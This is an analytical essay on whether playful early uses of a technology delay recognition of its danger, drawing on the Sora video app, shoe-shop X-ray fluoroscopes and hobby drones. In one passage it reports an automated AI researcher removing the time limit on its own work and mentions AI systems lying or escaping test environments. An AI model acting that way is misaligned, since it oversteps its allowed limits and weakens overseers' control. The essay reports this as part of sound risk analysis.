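# Whether Playful Early Uses of a Technology Delay Recognition of Its Danger

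## The claim and how it can be tested

Some technologies reach the public as entertainment well before most people think of them as dangerous. Sora, an app that the AI company OpenAI released on 30 September 2025, turned typed requests into ten-second videos. NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) described videos on the app of dogs driving cars and Jesus playing Minecraft. Six weeks later, The Star's *Watchdog group Public Citizen demands OpenAI withdraw AI video app Sora* (2025) reported that campaigners wanted the app withdrawn and that experts were warning about non-consensual images and realistic deepfakes, which are images, video or sound of a real person made or altered with machine learning.

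The question of whether a playful start changes how soon people notice a technology's danger is older than AI. It applies to shoe-shop X-ray machines and hobby drones as well as to face-swap apps, cloned celebrity voices, ChatGPT and companion chatbots. All of these gave pleasure to many people and harmed some. Playful use here means use for amusement, for novelty or as a hobby, with no practical aim.

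### Two opposite claims

The dulling claim is that playful early uses make people recognise a capability's danger later than they otherwise would. The alerting claim is that play makes them recognise it sooner, because it shows many people what the capability can do.

Within weeks of Sora's release, people had made both claims about it. Online safety experts said in NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) that OpenAI had in effect rebranded deepfakes as a light-hearted plaything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the other side in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. He said that video models that can fake anyone were coming soon, and that it was important to give society "a taste of what's coming". He cited OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as a precedent. Before its release, he said,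 people had shrugged at talk of artificial general intelligence, and then "all of a sudden they really cared".

Altman has an obvious commercial interest in that view, and a few minutes later in the same interview he says something that supports the other view. He says that when chatbots passed the popular version of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, the world panicked for a week or two and then carried on as before. It's also unclear what people started to care about when ChatGPT appeared, since some of them were thinking about homework or share prices. Recognition is narrower than interest. It means that a named audience (experts, officials, companies or the public) takes a specific danger seriously.

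"Delay" also needs defining, because it can mean that the public worries less, that experts and officials turn to the danger later, or that rules arrive later. One can happen without the others. The public can find a new gadget amusing while regulators draft a ban, and regulators can understand a hazard for years without acting. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* quotes the preface to a large European study of environmental and health hazards, which says that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in those histories than a lack of information. If the same is true of technologies first used for play, a late law is weak evidence that the danger was recognized late.

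Lower public worry is harder still to interpret. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) described the Sora app as probably one more step in society's "grudging adjustment" to AI. Someone who is no longer shocked by fake videos may have sensibly learned to distrust video, or may have stopped thinking about the problem. Both people would give similar answers to a survey question about worry. So a fall in worry supports the dulling claim only if the danger has not also fallen, or if people have become less careful as well as less worried.

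### Four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare cases as different as a shoe-shop X-ray machine and a chatbot:

- First popular playful use: when large numbers of people, beyond the inventors and their colleagues, begin using the capability for fun.
- First specific expert warning: when someone with relevant knowledge publicly describes the particular danger. General unease about new technology doesn't count.
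- First documented serious harm: when there is a record of an injury, a crime or a comparable loss that the capability made possible.
- First binding response: when a law, an enforceable rule or a product withdrawal takes aim at the danger. A statement of concern doesn't count.

The recognition lag is the time between the first playful use and the first binding response, and the other two dates divide it into stages. Several years of play without an expert warning would suggest that experts were slow. If experts warned promptly but no rule followed for a decade, that would suggest legislators, companies or the public were slow. If the warning came before the play, the play did not stop experts from seeing the danger, though it may have had other effects.

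The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a good precedent for this kind of record-keeping. The agency asked specialists in each hazard to identify the dates of the early warnings and analyse how people had used the information, or failed to. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, it also told them to judge decisions by the spirit of the times instead of by hindsight. That instruction matters here too, because a warning that looks obvious now may have been one of fifty that year, with the other forty-nine coming to nothing.

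The dates in the Sora case can easily mislead. Measured from the app's release, the first expert warnings came within ten days. But the experts who spoke to NPR were repeating fears that, like the capability itself, were older than the app. One was the "liar's dividend", the worry that powerful people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes once fakes are common. The end date can mislead too. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gave the company's reasons as a narrower focus and scarce computing power. A withdrawal for those reasons is not a binding response, though readers could mistake it for the company giving way to its critics if they saw a headline such as that of AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), which goes on to mention deepfake concerns.

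The dulling claim is that playful use makes people recognize a danger later *than they otherwise would have*. Even four reliable dates would not settle this, because a single lag of any length doesn't show how long recognition would have taken without the playful use. The nearest thing to a control group is the record of hazards that had no playful phase.

### How play might cause delay

Five routes from play to delay seem plausible:

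- Pleasant feelings lower judged risk, because people tend to rate a thing they enjoy as safer (psychologists call this the affect heuristic).
- Harmless exposure breeds familiarity, so that after a few hundred fake videos that hurt nobody, the next one gets less scrutiny.
- The label "toy" or "entertainment" puts a product under lighter rules than it would face as a medical device or an aircraft.
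- Users and sellers become a lobby, with a pastime or an income to lose if controls arrive.
- Gradual improvement leaves no moment of alarm, since no version is much more dangerous than the one before it.

Experiments can test the first two, which concern individual psychology, but the results may not be clear-cut. In NPR's account, people were growing both familiar with Sora's output and fed up with it, which doesn't quite fit the familiarity route.

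The lobby route had a small test in Sora's second week. After OpenAI tightened its filters, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* found users protesting that they could hardly make anything without triggering a violation notice. They were annoyed about an entertainment app and were far from being an organised lobby. Their annoyance does not seem to have slowed OpenAI much, since NPR reported two days later that regular users were finding the app more restrictive. The lobby route will matter only if somebody turns such irritation into votes, lawsuits or lost revenue.

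The blogger Scott Alexander makes the best case for gradual improvement as an explanation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, he recalls that in 2010 it was easy to say that a dangerous AI would lie to users, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test environment. By 2024 AI systems had done a version of each, but the details made each case less alarming. For example, an automated researcher from the Japanese startup Sakana removed the time limit on its own work. But its coding component worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix, and the error was that time had run out. Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

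That argument is of limited use for the dulling claim, for two reasons. First, Alexander doesn't think the calm is plainly mistaken, since each deflating explanation was more or less correct. Alexander's complaint is that it becomes very hard to say in advance where to draw a line. Second, Sakana's system was a research tool, and nobody was playing with it. If small steps are enough to prevent alarm, they prevent it for serious and amusing technologies alike, so a delay that comes entirely from small steps is not evidence about the effect of play.

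### Other reasons a response comes late

Slow responses to danger are common, and most explanations of them don't involve fun. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume of case studies, lists reasons for delay that include the novelty of the problems, badly evaluated information, strong opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments, and institutions that favour the status quo and the short term. Amusement is not on the list, though the cases cover technologies that probably amused few people, such as leaded petrol, vinyl chloride and DDT.

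For technologies that did begin as play, the most serious rival explanation may be that the early versions were weak. According to the British Film Institute, the first deepfake videos had very poor image quality and improved quickly because their makers shared the methods openly. Nina Schick's *Deepfake apps are here and we can’t let them run amok* made a similar point about phone apps, whose results were not highly realistic at a time when a convincing fake still took expertise and hardware. A person who saw one of those clips and felt no fear had judged that clip correctly. If that person made a mistake, it was failing to ask what the clips would look like three years later, and people make the same mistake about technologies that aren't amusing.

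The remaining rival explanations concern power and procedure. The first victims may have had little influence, so legislators could go years without having to deal with the harm. Industry may have resisted. The law may also be slow. The Conversation's *Celebrity deepfakes are all over TikTok* described legislation, regulation and detection software struggling to keep up, and cited United Nations researchers who had shown that a realistic fake speech could be made in as little as 13 minutes. Even a legislature that was alarmed from the first day would have looked late at that pace.

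Some of these rival explanations are hard to separate from the routes above. Sellers who fight regulation appear on both lists, and their opposition supports the dulling claim only if play gave them an extra advantage, such as millions of fond users or a reputation for harmlessness that a chemical company could not have bought. Weak early versions also appear on both lists, because weakness is part of what makes a thing look like a toy. In general, the rivals predict that a hazard of the same kind without playful uses, but with similar victims and an equally determined industry, would have taken just as long to regulate, while the dulling claim predicts that it would have taken less time.

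### The toys that nobody remembers

A list of dangerous things that began as amusements is easy to compile but is poor evidence. The political scientist Geddes (1990) explained why in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, using an example from development economics. Scholars who studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil had noticed that their governments kept labour under tight control, and many concluded that this contributed to growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, more repression went with faster growth, and repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.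 The studies of economic miracles had left out slow-growing countries, which had repressed their workers just as often.

The same thing can happen with toys. Amusements that stayed harmless are forgotten, and so are those whose dangers somebody spotted and fixed early, because there was never a disaster to write about. The remaining cases are those in which play came first and recognition came late, and they would look much the same whether or not play caused the delay.

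The missing cases are hard to fill in. The first *Late lessons* volume contained only hazards that authorities had missed. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four (the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight). About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The chapter counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed hazard and there was high confidence afterwards that it posed no such risk. This excludes any scare about a toy that faded without regulation, and we would need to count those scares to judge whether people are too relaxed about toys.

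The technology industry has long debated a version of this claim that concerns success instead of danger. In January 2010 the investor Chris Dixon published a short essay, available in full as Mediaite's *When Toys Disrupt*, arguing that the next big thing "always starts out being dismissed as a 'toy.'" Techdirt's *The Next Big Innovation Will Start Out Looking Like A Toy* (2010) noted that the idea builds on the business scholar Clayton Christensen's work on why established firms ignore products that aren't yet good enough. In this account, technologies improve faster than people's needs grow. The first telephone carried a voice only a mile or two, which was useless to the railways that Western Union served, so Western Union turned it down. Dixon cautioned that plenty of toy-like products stay toys. People remember the slogan more than the caution, and Dixon has since applied it to TikTok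 in *The next big tech trend will start out looking like a toy*.

Others have put it more strongly. NEXT Conference's *New tech "is a toy"* (2016) quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky as saying that being called a toy is "necessary, but not sufficient" for becoming the next big thing. Quartz lists fifteen technologies that were ridiculed or ignored before they succeeded, among them the telephone, electric cars and the internet. The list leaves out technologies that failed, much as a list of toys that turned dangerous leaves out those that stayed harmless.

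The analyst Benedict Evans thinks both sides of the argument are empty. "That's just a toy" and "successful things often started out looking like toys" are each true of many cases, Evans, in *Not even wrong*, wrote in 2017, and neither has any predictive value. The point can be put as arithmetic. By Bayes' rule, learning that something looks like a toy multiplies the odds that it will prove dangerous by this ratio:

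P(looks like a toy | dangerous) ÷ P(looks like a toy | harmless)

If nine in ten dangerous technologies looked like toys at first, and nine in ten harmless ones did too, the ratio of the two rates is one, and looking like a toy doesn't change the odds that a technology is dangerous. Lists of technologies remembered for proving dangerous provide only the first rate.

Evans proposed asking whether a technology has a roadmap for improvement. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 and the rocket pack of 1960 could each carry one person a few hundred metres. Anyone who understood the aeroplane could see how bigger engines and better materials would improve it, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The rocket pack flew for 21 seconds because a person could carry only that much fuel, and more fuel meant more weight. Sixty years of work have extended the flight to about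 30 seconds. Evans also advised looking at a technology's capability and ignoring its first application. Edison expected people to use recorded sound for sermons, and anyone who argued about the demand for sermons would have missed what a recording could do.

Both pieces of advice apply fairly well to danger. Applying them to a comic face-swap means examining the power to put anyone's face on anything and the obstacles to making the result convincing. But the outcome of the roadmap test depends on who applies it. In the same essay, published five years before ChatGPT came out, Evans saw no clear roadmap to a voice assistant that could answer any question a person might ask. He thought that would probably need general AI, which was "(at best) a few decades away".

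## X-ray machines in shoe shops

X-rays became a public amusement within months of their discovery, and they injured some of the first people to put on shows with them. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen published the discovery on 28 December 1895. By May 1896, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Clarence Dally the Man Who Gave Thomas Edison X-Ray Vision*, hundreds of people were queuing at a New York exhibition where Edison and his assistant Dally demonstrated the fluoroscope, a viewer that shows a live X-ray image on a glowing screen. Quartz's *The X-ray craze of 1896* quotes a writer who by the middle of that year was tired of X-ray demonstrations in every lecture room and X-ray jokes at the theatre. Tufts Now's *X-Ray Vision* (2012) reports that Herbert Hawks was demonstrating X-rays for hours at a time in Bloomingdale's department store that summer.

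Hawks soon became one of the first reported casualties. *Deleterious Effects of X Rays on the Human Body*, an article of 12 August 1896, described an H. D. Hawks, evidently the same man, who had to stop after four days of working beside a powerful X-ray set for two or three hours at a time. Another exhibition operator reported in *The Phonoscope*, a magazine of the period, that their fingers had peeled twice and their nails had fallen off. The operator finally avoided further irritation by letting visitors hold the objects in the beam.

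Experimenters were getting hurt too. In *Hazards of ionising radiation* (1995), the epidemiologist Richard Doll dates the first injury to within three months of the discovery of X-rays. He describes one experimenter who developed a bald patch while trying to detect a coin through his own head. Specialists argued for several years about the cause of such injuries. Some blamed electrical discharges, others ozone or ultraviolet light, and in May 1898 William Rollins still insisted in *Burning by Röntgen Rays* that the rays themselves could not burn anyone. Experiments on rats settled the matter in 1900, and Rollins confirmed the result.

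In February 1898 Stover, in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, told fellow doctors in Denver that fear of X-ray burns was spreading among lay people and seriously hampering surgeons. He blamed the press, above all a lurid story about a young woman who had lost the hair on one side of her head. To show that the fear was groundless, he described standing with the tube a couple of inches from his chest while others watched his heart, about thirty times for fifteen minutes each. So two years after the craze began, the public was rightly worried about a danger that at least one doctor dismissed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that playful uses dulled people's sense of the danger. If anything, the shows had helped to reveal it, since they kept operators beside the tube for hours.

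### A cabinet with three viewing ports

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope arrived a generation later. *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from the Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU) radiation instrument collection, describes a wooden cabinet with an opening near the bottom for the customer's feet. With both feet inside, the customer was in effect standing on an X-ray tube, with one millimetre of aluminium in between. The rays passed up through the feet and produced an image of the bones and the outline of the shoe on a fluorescent screen. Three viewing ports on top let the child, the parent and the shop assistant look at the same time. A timer could be set for exposures of 5 to 45 seconds and was usually set to 20.

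Several people claimed to have invented the shoe-shop X-ray machine, but Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, probably has the best case. During the First World War he used a fluoroscope to examine injured soldiers' feet without taking off their boots, and in 1920 he showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention. It cost $900. Matthew Adrian in Milwaukee and the Pedoscope Company in England brought out similar machines at about the same time. According to ORAU, by the early 1950s American shops were using about 10,000 of the machines, British shops about 3,000 and Canadian shops about 1,000.

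Children loved the X-ray machines. The health physicist Paul Frame, who grew up in Toronto, told Smithsonian magazine in *Here's Looking at You, Kids* that friends used to go into shoe shops just to put their feet in the machine. "Seeing the greenish yellow image of your bones was great fun," he said. The shops knew that children liked the machines, and the Wisconsin Historical Society's *X-Ray Shoe Fitting Machine* quotes the line "Kiddies love it!" from a 1947 Canadian trade journal.

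*Baring the Sole* (Duffin and Hayter, 2000), the standard history of the shoe-fitting fluoroscope, traces how public enthusiasm and trust turned into suspicion and fear. It concludes that the machine was "nothing more nor less than an elaborate form of advertising", aimed especially at mothers, who were under pressure to raise children by expert advice. While a child played at wiggling its toes on the screen, the mother watching through the next viewing port thought she was being careful. Any effect of play on recognition of the danger therefore has to be separated from the effect of the machine's scientific appearance.

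### How much radiation, and to whom

In 1949 Charles Williams of the Harvard School of Public Health published measurements of twelve working machines, which gave the feet between 0.5 and 5.8 röntgens (R) per second, or 10 to 116 R over a 20-second viewing. The röntgen is a unit based on the electric charge that X-rays release in air. One röntgen deposits roughly 0.01 gray in soft tissue, where a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram, so each viewing gave the feet about 0.1 to 1.2 gray. ORAU also cites lower measurements from the late 1940s, of 7 to 14 R per viewing.

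According to the figures used in *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015), skin starts to redden after a single dose of about 2 gray. To reach that level, a child would have needed two viewings in quick succession in the worst of Williams's machines, or fifteen to thirty in a more ordinary one. Nearly every customer therefore left the shop with no visible injury. Doctors worried about slower effects. Louis Hempelmann, also at Harvard, warned in the same issue of the New England Journal of Medicine that uncontrolled use could disturb the growth of children's feet and damage skin and bone marrow.

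It is still unclear whether any customer was harmed. ORAU knows of no reported injuries to customers. However, The Henry Ford's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* (2025), an essay by a museum curator, mentions a 1950 report by Los Angeles health officers of abnormal bone growth in children. Any cancers that appeared decades later would be almost impossible to trace to a shoe shop.

Shop assistants faced a different risk because they were there every day, though distance protected them fairly well. Williams measured a little over 0.1 R per hour ten feet in front of a running machine, so an assistant who stood there for twenty viewings a day would have received about 0.01 R a day, a tenth of the American Standards Association's 1946 limit for industrial X-ray work. But many assistants reached into the beam to squeeze the shoe, and a hand there could receive 0.5 R in one second, even in the weakest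 machine Williams tested.

ORAU describes a saleswoman who used a machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years and developed dermatitis of the hands. Her dose is unknown, but ten viewings a day over ten years is about 30,000 viewings, and one second in the beam at each would add up to roughly 150 gray. Kemerink and colleagues cite 69 gray, accumulated over a long period, as enough to cause lasting damage in half of those exposed. A shoe model was burned so severely that surgeons amputated her leg.

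### From limits to bans

In 1946 the American Standards Association recommended that the feet receive no more than 2 R in a five-second exposure, and that children have no more than twelve exposures a year. The first systematic survey, in 1948, covered 43 machines in Detroit. *When x-rays were all the rage* (Marsh, 2020) gives their range as 16 to 75 R per minute. The recommended limit is equivalent to 24 R per minute, so the strongest machines delivered about three times the limit. The Henry Ford attributes that range to only about a fifth of the machines, which would make the survey less alarming. Other surveys of the period found more than 60 per cent of machines over the limit.

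New York State adopted similar requirements in 1948, and other states and cities followed. Because the rules varied, the manufacturers asked a national body of industrial hygienists for a uniform standard. They got one in 1950 and advertised that they met it. That same year Carl Braestrup, senior physicist for New York City's hospitals, publicly warned of burns and leukaemia, especially in children. The District of Columbia allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate the machines, and Massachusetts later allowed only doctors to do so. Pennsylvania passed the first outright ban in 1957.

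The sources disagree about how quickly other states followed. The Wisconsin Historical Society counts 34 bans by 1960, but Healio's *The shoe-fitting fluoroscope* (2008) counts 33 by 1970. The later count fits Marsh's statement that 17 states still allowed the machines that year. According to ORAU, Duffin and Hayter found no British or Canadian legislation, and a few machines stayed in use in both countries until at least 1970.

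The four dates look like this, with X-rays in general alongside for comparison:

| | X-rays in general | Shoe-fitting machine |
|---|---|---|
| First popular playful use | 1896 | Mid-1920s (first shown in 1920) |
| First specific expert warning | 1896 | 1925 for staff, late 1940s for customers |
| First documented serious harm | 1896 | 1950 (the amputation) |
| First binding response | Voluntary guidelines only, from 1915 | 1948 (New York limits); first ban in 1957 |

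It thus took a little over twenty years for the shoe machine's danger to be recognized, or about thirty if only a ban counts as recognition. New York set its limits before the first well-documented serious injury. Officials there acted on measurements and on what they knew about radiation from elsewhere.

### What kept the knowledge out of the shops

Radiologists knew that X-rays could kill well before Lowe's convention. Dally died of cancer in 1904 after losing both arms, and by 1908 the American Roentgen Ray Society had counted 47 deaths. In 1925 Christina Jordan, the wife of a pioneer of X-ray diagnosis, wrote to The Times about the radiation that shoe shop assistants were receiving. She distinguished between a scientist killed by X-rays, whom she called a "martyr to science", and a "martyr to commerce".

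Marsh describes the two replies The Times printed. Charles Baber, a London shoe retailer, had used a machine since 1921 and had seen no harm to himself or his staff. The manufacturer's representative pointed out that the National Physical Laboratory had tested and certified the machine, and called this "conclusive evidence that there is no danger whatever". Neither man said the machine was only a bit of fun.

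Baber's argument was honest, but four years was too short a trial. Kemerink and colleagues studied early X-ray workers who eventually died of skin cancer, and found that chronic dermatitis appeared on average eight years after they started work, cancer or the loss of a finger after nearly twenty, and death after thirty. A shopkeeper could watch his staff carefully for years and see no sign of harm. The slow onset of injury could alone explain much of the delay in recognizing the danger, and it is unrelated to whether children enjoyed the machine.

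Specialists had also become less worried about radiation, and their reasons were defensible. Kemerink and colleagues roughly estimate that someone who took up X-ray work in 1896 had a 10 to 25 per cent chance of eventually dying from it. The risk fell to 1 or 2 per cent for those who started between 1900 and 1908, and was close to zero by 1935. Doll writes that from 1928 until the atomic bombs of 1945, experts thought they had learned to use radiation safely, and that avoiding visible tissue damage was generally enough to avoid cancer. By that standard, a machine that left customers' feet looking normal seemed safe. Newspapers repeated this reassurance. The Greymouth Evening Star's *X-RAY MARTYR* (1925) told New Zealand readers about a London radiographer's twenty years of suffering, and added that his sacrifice had made the hospital's operators "immune from risk".

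In one anecdote, radiologists did object to the shoe machine. Clarence Karrer, whose family sold X-ray equipment in Milwaukee, is supposed to have built some in about 1924 and stopped when radiologists complained that the machines "lowered the dignity of the profession". ORAU traces the story to a 1978 letter about a chance conversation, so it deserves some caution. If the story is accurate, the radiologists noticed the machine's frivolity but worried about their own standing instead of the customers' feet.

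Amusement is more likely to have prolonged the machines' use. Retailers counted on children to drag their parents in, and in 1950, when the warnings were already public, Los Angeles shop owners said that parents' demand obliged them to keep the machines. Play thus helped create a lobby for keeping them, though part of the demand came from parents who believed the machines helped fit shoes. The lobby was not very strong. By 1960 the machines had largely gone from American shops, which the Wisconsin Historical Society attributes less to regulation than to well-informed customers beginning to stay away because of them. Duffin and Hayter connect the change of mood with a wider shift in attitudes to radiation, which seemed less wonderful after Hiroshima.

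A less strict legal classification may also have helped the machines escape scrutiny. The protection committees of the 1910s and 1920s wrote for radiologists and their staff, so shoe-shop machines fell outside their scope. But the committees would have overlooked a dull piece of shop equipment just as easily. The machine's medical look probably reassured people more than its charm did, since it gave parents a reason to think that experts had approved it.

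X-ray machines also injured people in places where nobody used them for play. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, Eller (1920) warned fellow dentists about a machine bought for the surgery. The suppliers had repeatedly assured Eller that it needed no lead screen, but within about a year Eller's fingers had broken out in a rash. According to The Henry Ford, a fluoroscope in a California shipyard's first-aid station inflicted mutilating injuries on 57 workers between 1941 and 1943, more than twenty years after the shoe machine's debut. Asbestos and leaded petrol also stayed in use for decades after early warnings, though neither was used for fun. If knowledge of the danger failed to reach a dentist's surgery and a first-aid station, children's enjoyment is not needed to explain why it failed to reach a shoe shop. That enjoyment probably does help to explain why there were 10,000 shoe-shop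 machines by the time somebody measured them.

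## Hobby drones

Warnings about hobby drones came before the drones were popular, unlike warnings about the shoe-shop X-ray machines. Specialists were writing about armed model aircraft several years before most people had seen a quadcopter, a small four-rotor helicopter that a beginner can fly. The French company Parrot began selling one steered from an iPhone in 2010. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which was steady enough to carry a small camera, and people used it to film their holidays and their roofs. *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations* (Spivak and Deeks, 2017) quotes a count of 764,830 hobbyists registered with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

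Flying radio-controlled model aeroplanes is a much older hobby than flying quadcopters, and the American Academy of Model Aeronautics dates from 1936. Whether the playful phase of drones began then or in 2010 depends on whether a quadcopter is a new kind of machine or just the latest model aeroplane. American legislators and judges debated a version of this question for much of the 2010s.

### Who had heard the warnings

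*Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016), a West Point catalogue of terrorists' use of drones, traces the first documented case to 1993, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was experimenting with a remote-control helicopter as a way to spread the nerve agent sarin. The sect never used the helicopter in an attack, including its release of sarin in the Tokyo subway less than two years later.

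After September 2001 the warnings quickly reached senior people. In mid-2002 Christopher Bolkcom of the Congressional Research Service told a Senate subcommittee that cruise missiles and drones would appeal to terrorists because they were cheap, potentially accurate and likely to get past air defences. That summer Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly sent the White House a classified memorandum on the subject, according to Gormley's *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons*. In October a trade magazine for security managers published a former intelligence officer's count of 43 cases in which terrorist groups had threatened, developed or used remote-control weapons. In 2004 GAO, Congress's audit office, told a House subcommittee that drones were a growing threat and that the Commerce Department should review an export rule meant to keep missile technology from non-state groups.

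So the White House and both houses of Congress had heard about the danger by 2004, but much of what they heard concerned bigger machines. Gormley worried most about kit aeroplanes, which can carry 150 to 300 pounds, and thought model aircraft were limited because they could lift only a few pounds.

The Russian arms-control researcher Eugene Miasnikov thought a payload of a few pounds would be enough for a terrorist attack. His *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) was addressed to both government agencies and the Russian public because, he argued, the agencies could not deal with the problem alone. In a talk to the French Air Force Academy, *The Threat of the Use of Small UAVs by Terrorists* (2011), he named model aircraft as the most worrisome source of danger because anyone could buy the parts and no law controlled building or testing them. He also said that it would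 be a mistake to overplay the threat, which was not anyone's top concern.

Some of Miasnikov's best evidence came from hobbyists. Amateurs had flown a five-kilogram model across the Atlantic, and he closed the talk with a video by hobbyists who had flown a model plane over New York. Rassler also drew on hobbyists, citing an American who fired a handgun from a remote-control helicopter in 2008 and a Connecticut teenager who mounted a flamethrower on a drone in 2015. He recommended that the US government keep a systematic record of such inventions, since most of the important developments were happening in public. This is good evidence for the alerting claim, at least among specialists, because they used hobbyists' public demonstrations to learn what the machines could do.

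Few others did much with the notes. Miasnikov eventually learned of one official response when Russian model flyers posted online what appeared to be a regional police order from July 2008. The order cited his report and told officers to build ties with modelling clubs to get information about suspects. He didn't know whether anyone had carried it out.

Sceptics mostly argued that attackers had better weapons available. Schneier (2006), in *The Ultimate Terrorist Threat*, mocked a news story about explosive model planes as a "movie-plot threat". When a reader objected, Schneier, a well-known security writer, replied that the attack was obviously practical and that the problem was the hype. Readers who flew models pointed out that a car bomb could carry far more explosive. One thought a man with a shotgun could bring the plane down, and added that the attackers would need a truck to get it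 near the target. Jackson (2008), in *Evaluating novel threats to the homeland*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reached a similar view more carefully. According to Rassler's summary, the study compared drones with guns, bombs and other weapons, found that drones had no major advantage against similar targets, and called them a "niche threat" that terrorists would sometimes pursue. SpaceNews reported that the study recommended spending on law enforcement and export control before buying sensors and interceptors.

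That judgement was defensible for the aircraft of 2008, but it would have been a poor forecast for 2016, when buyers no longer needed any skill at building or flying. Hardly anyone in these exchanges argued that model planes were safe because they were fun.

In September 2011, American counterterrorism sources told Homeland Security Today they were surprised that nobody had yet attacked a federal building with a model plane. That month prosecutors charged Rezwan Ferdaus, a 26-year-old American, with planning to fly large radio-controlled aircraft packed with explosives at targets including the Pentagon and the Capitol.

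### Mosul

The Islamic State first used its drones much as other buyers did, for filming. The Lowy Institute's *Commercial drones* (2017) dates the first definite sign of the group's drone use to August 2014, when a YouTube video showed footage from a quadcopter over a Syrian air base near Raqqa. The group had used the flight to find ways into the base, and its fighters later used them to capture it. In the siege of Kobane, the group used quadcopters to locate targets for artillery and help gunners correct their aim.

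Two years later, in October 2016, Kurdish forces in Iraq brought down an Islamic State drone, and two soldiers took it back to their base to inspect it. A bomb hidden inside killed them both. *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova, 2017) explains that the trick worked because nobody had tried it before, and that it probably wouldn't work for long. The soldiers were treating the drone as a source of intelligence, which is what captured drones had been until then.

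The Lowy Institute dates Islamic State's first attacks with bomb-dropping quadcopters in Mosul to early November 2016. A typical drone cost around $650. AFP's *IS using hobby drones to bomb Iraqi forces in Mosul* (2017) reported that on 11 January 2017 a US colonel advising the Iraqis confirmed that the drones were dropping munitions about the size of a small grenade. He added that Iraqi troops were shooting down many of the drones, which had become much less effective. The attacks peaked later, when the Lowy Institute counts up to 70 drones in the air over a 24-hour period, with as many as 12 armed ones at the same time. The strategist Peter Singer, quoted by Defense News, said the group flew more than 300 missions in one month, about a third of them armed.

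Pablo Chovil, a US Army officer who was in Mosul with the 82nd Airborne Division, called the drones "previously little more than toys" in *Air Superiority Under 2000 Feet* (War on the Rocks, 2018). But he gave a different reason for the Iraqis' early lack of urgency. Iraqi officers had reported drones overhead but could see no purpose in the flights. Nothing happened afterwards, so the Counter-Terrorism Service, Iraq's most elite ground force, saw no pressing need to respond.

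Two events changed that. First, people in a convoy returning from a meeting noticed a quadcopter overhead and soon came under mortar fire. The shells missed, but the connection between the drone and the attack was plain. A few days later, three drones hovered over a command vehicle and dropped munitions, killing and wounding several Iraqis while staff officers were still passing on the first report.

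Drones surprised Iraqi and coalition planners again in the assault on west Mosul. After several weeks of planning, neither had expected drones to be a significant threat. On the city's outskirts, some officers reported more than 30 in a day, guiding car bombs and mortar fire onto a stalled column. Coalition jets above 15,000 feet could do almost nothing about drones barely a foot across, and soldiers firing small arms usually failed to bring them down. American advisers then mounted a jamming system on an armoured truck, and it broke the deadlock the next day.

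It is hard to blame the planners' mistake before west Mosul on play, because drones had already killed men on their side. Chovil's details suggest that existing routines didn't cover drones, because air forces watched the high sky and infantry watched the street. Advisers had worked out where some drones were probably taking off, but they gave priority to other targets because a drone operator was neither an immediate threat to advancing troops nor a target that several layers of intelligence had confirmed.

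### A rule about the pilot's purpose

The legal story ran alongside all this with surprisingly little contact. For decades the FAA had left model aircraft alone, and flyers wanted to keep it that way. In August 2004 the association's president, Dave Brown, came back from a meeting with news of a change in vocabulary. Officials now said "unmanned aircraft", and Brown (2004), in *President’s Perspective*, warned members that the new term made the FAA's authority over their planes very clear. (Psychologists have since run experiments on whether the name given to a drone also changes how risky people think it is.)

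As the FAA prepared rules for small drones, the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which had 143,000 members, asked Congress for protection. Its members sent 90,000 letters in 2011, according to the academy's *Senate joins House in passing FAA bill, exemption for aeromodeling* (2012). The replies were warm and came from both parties. Model Aviation's *Congress is Listening* (2011) printed a selection in which one Republican called the hobby "a cherished recreational activity" that taught families about engineering, and a Democrat praised flyers' "impeccable safety records". Although politicians are usually polite about their constituents' hobbies, the letters show that affection for the hobby and its good safety record were used together to argue against regulation.

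The result was section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which the president signed on 14 February 2012, five months after prosecutors charged Ferdaus. It said that the FAA could not make any rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions. As Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, sets them out:

- The owner flies it strictly for hobby or recreation.
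- The owner follows a community's safety guidelines, within the programme of a nationwide organisation.
- It weighs no more than 55 pounds.
- It gives way to aircraft with people on board.
- Anyone flying it within five miles of an airport tells the airport and its control tower first.

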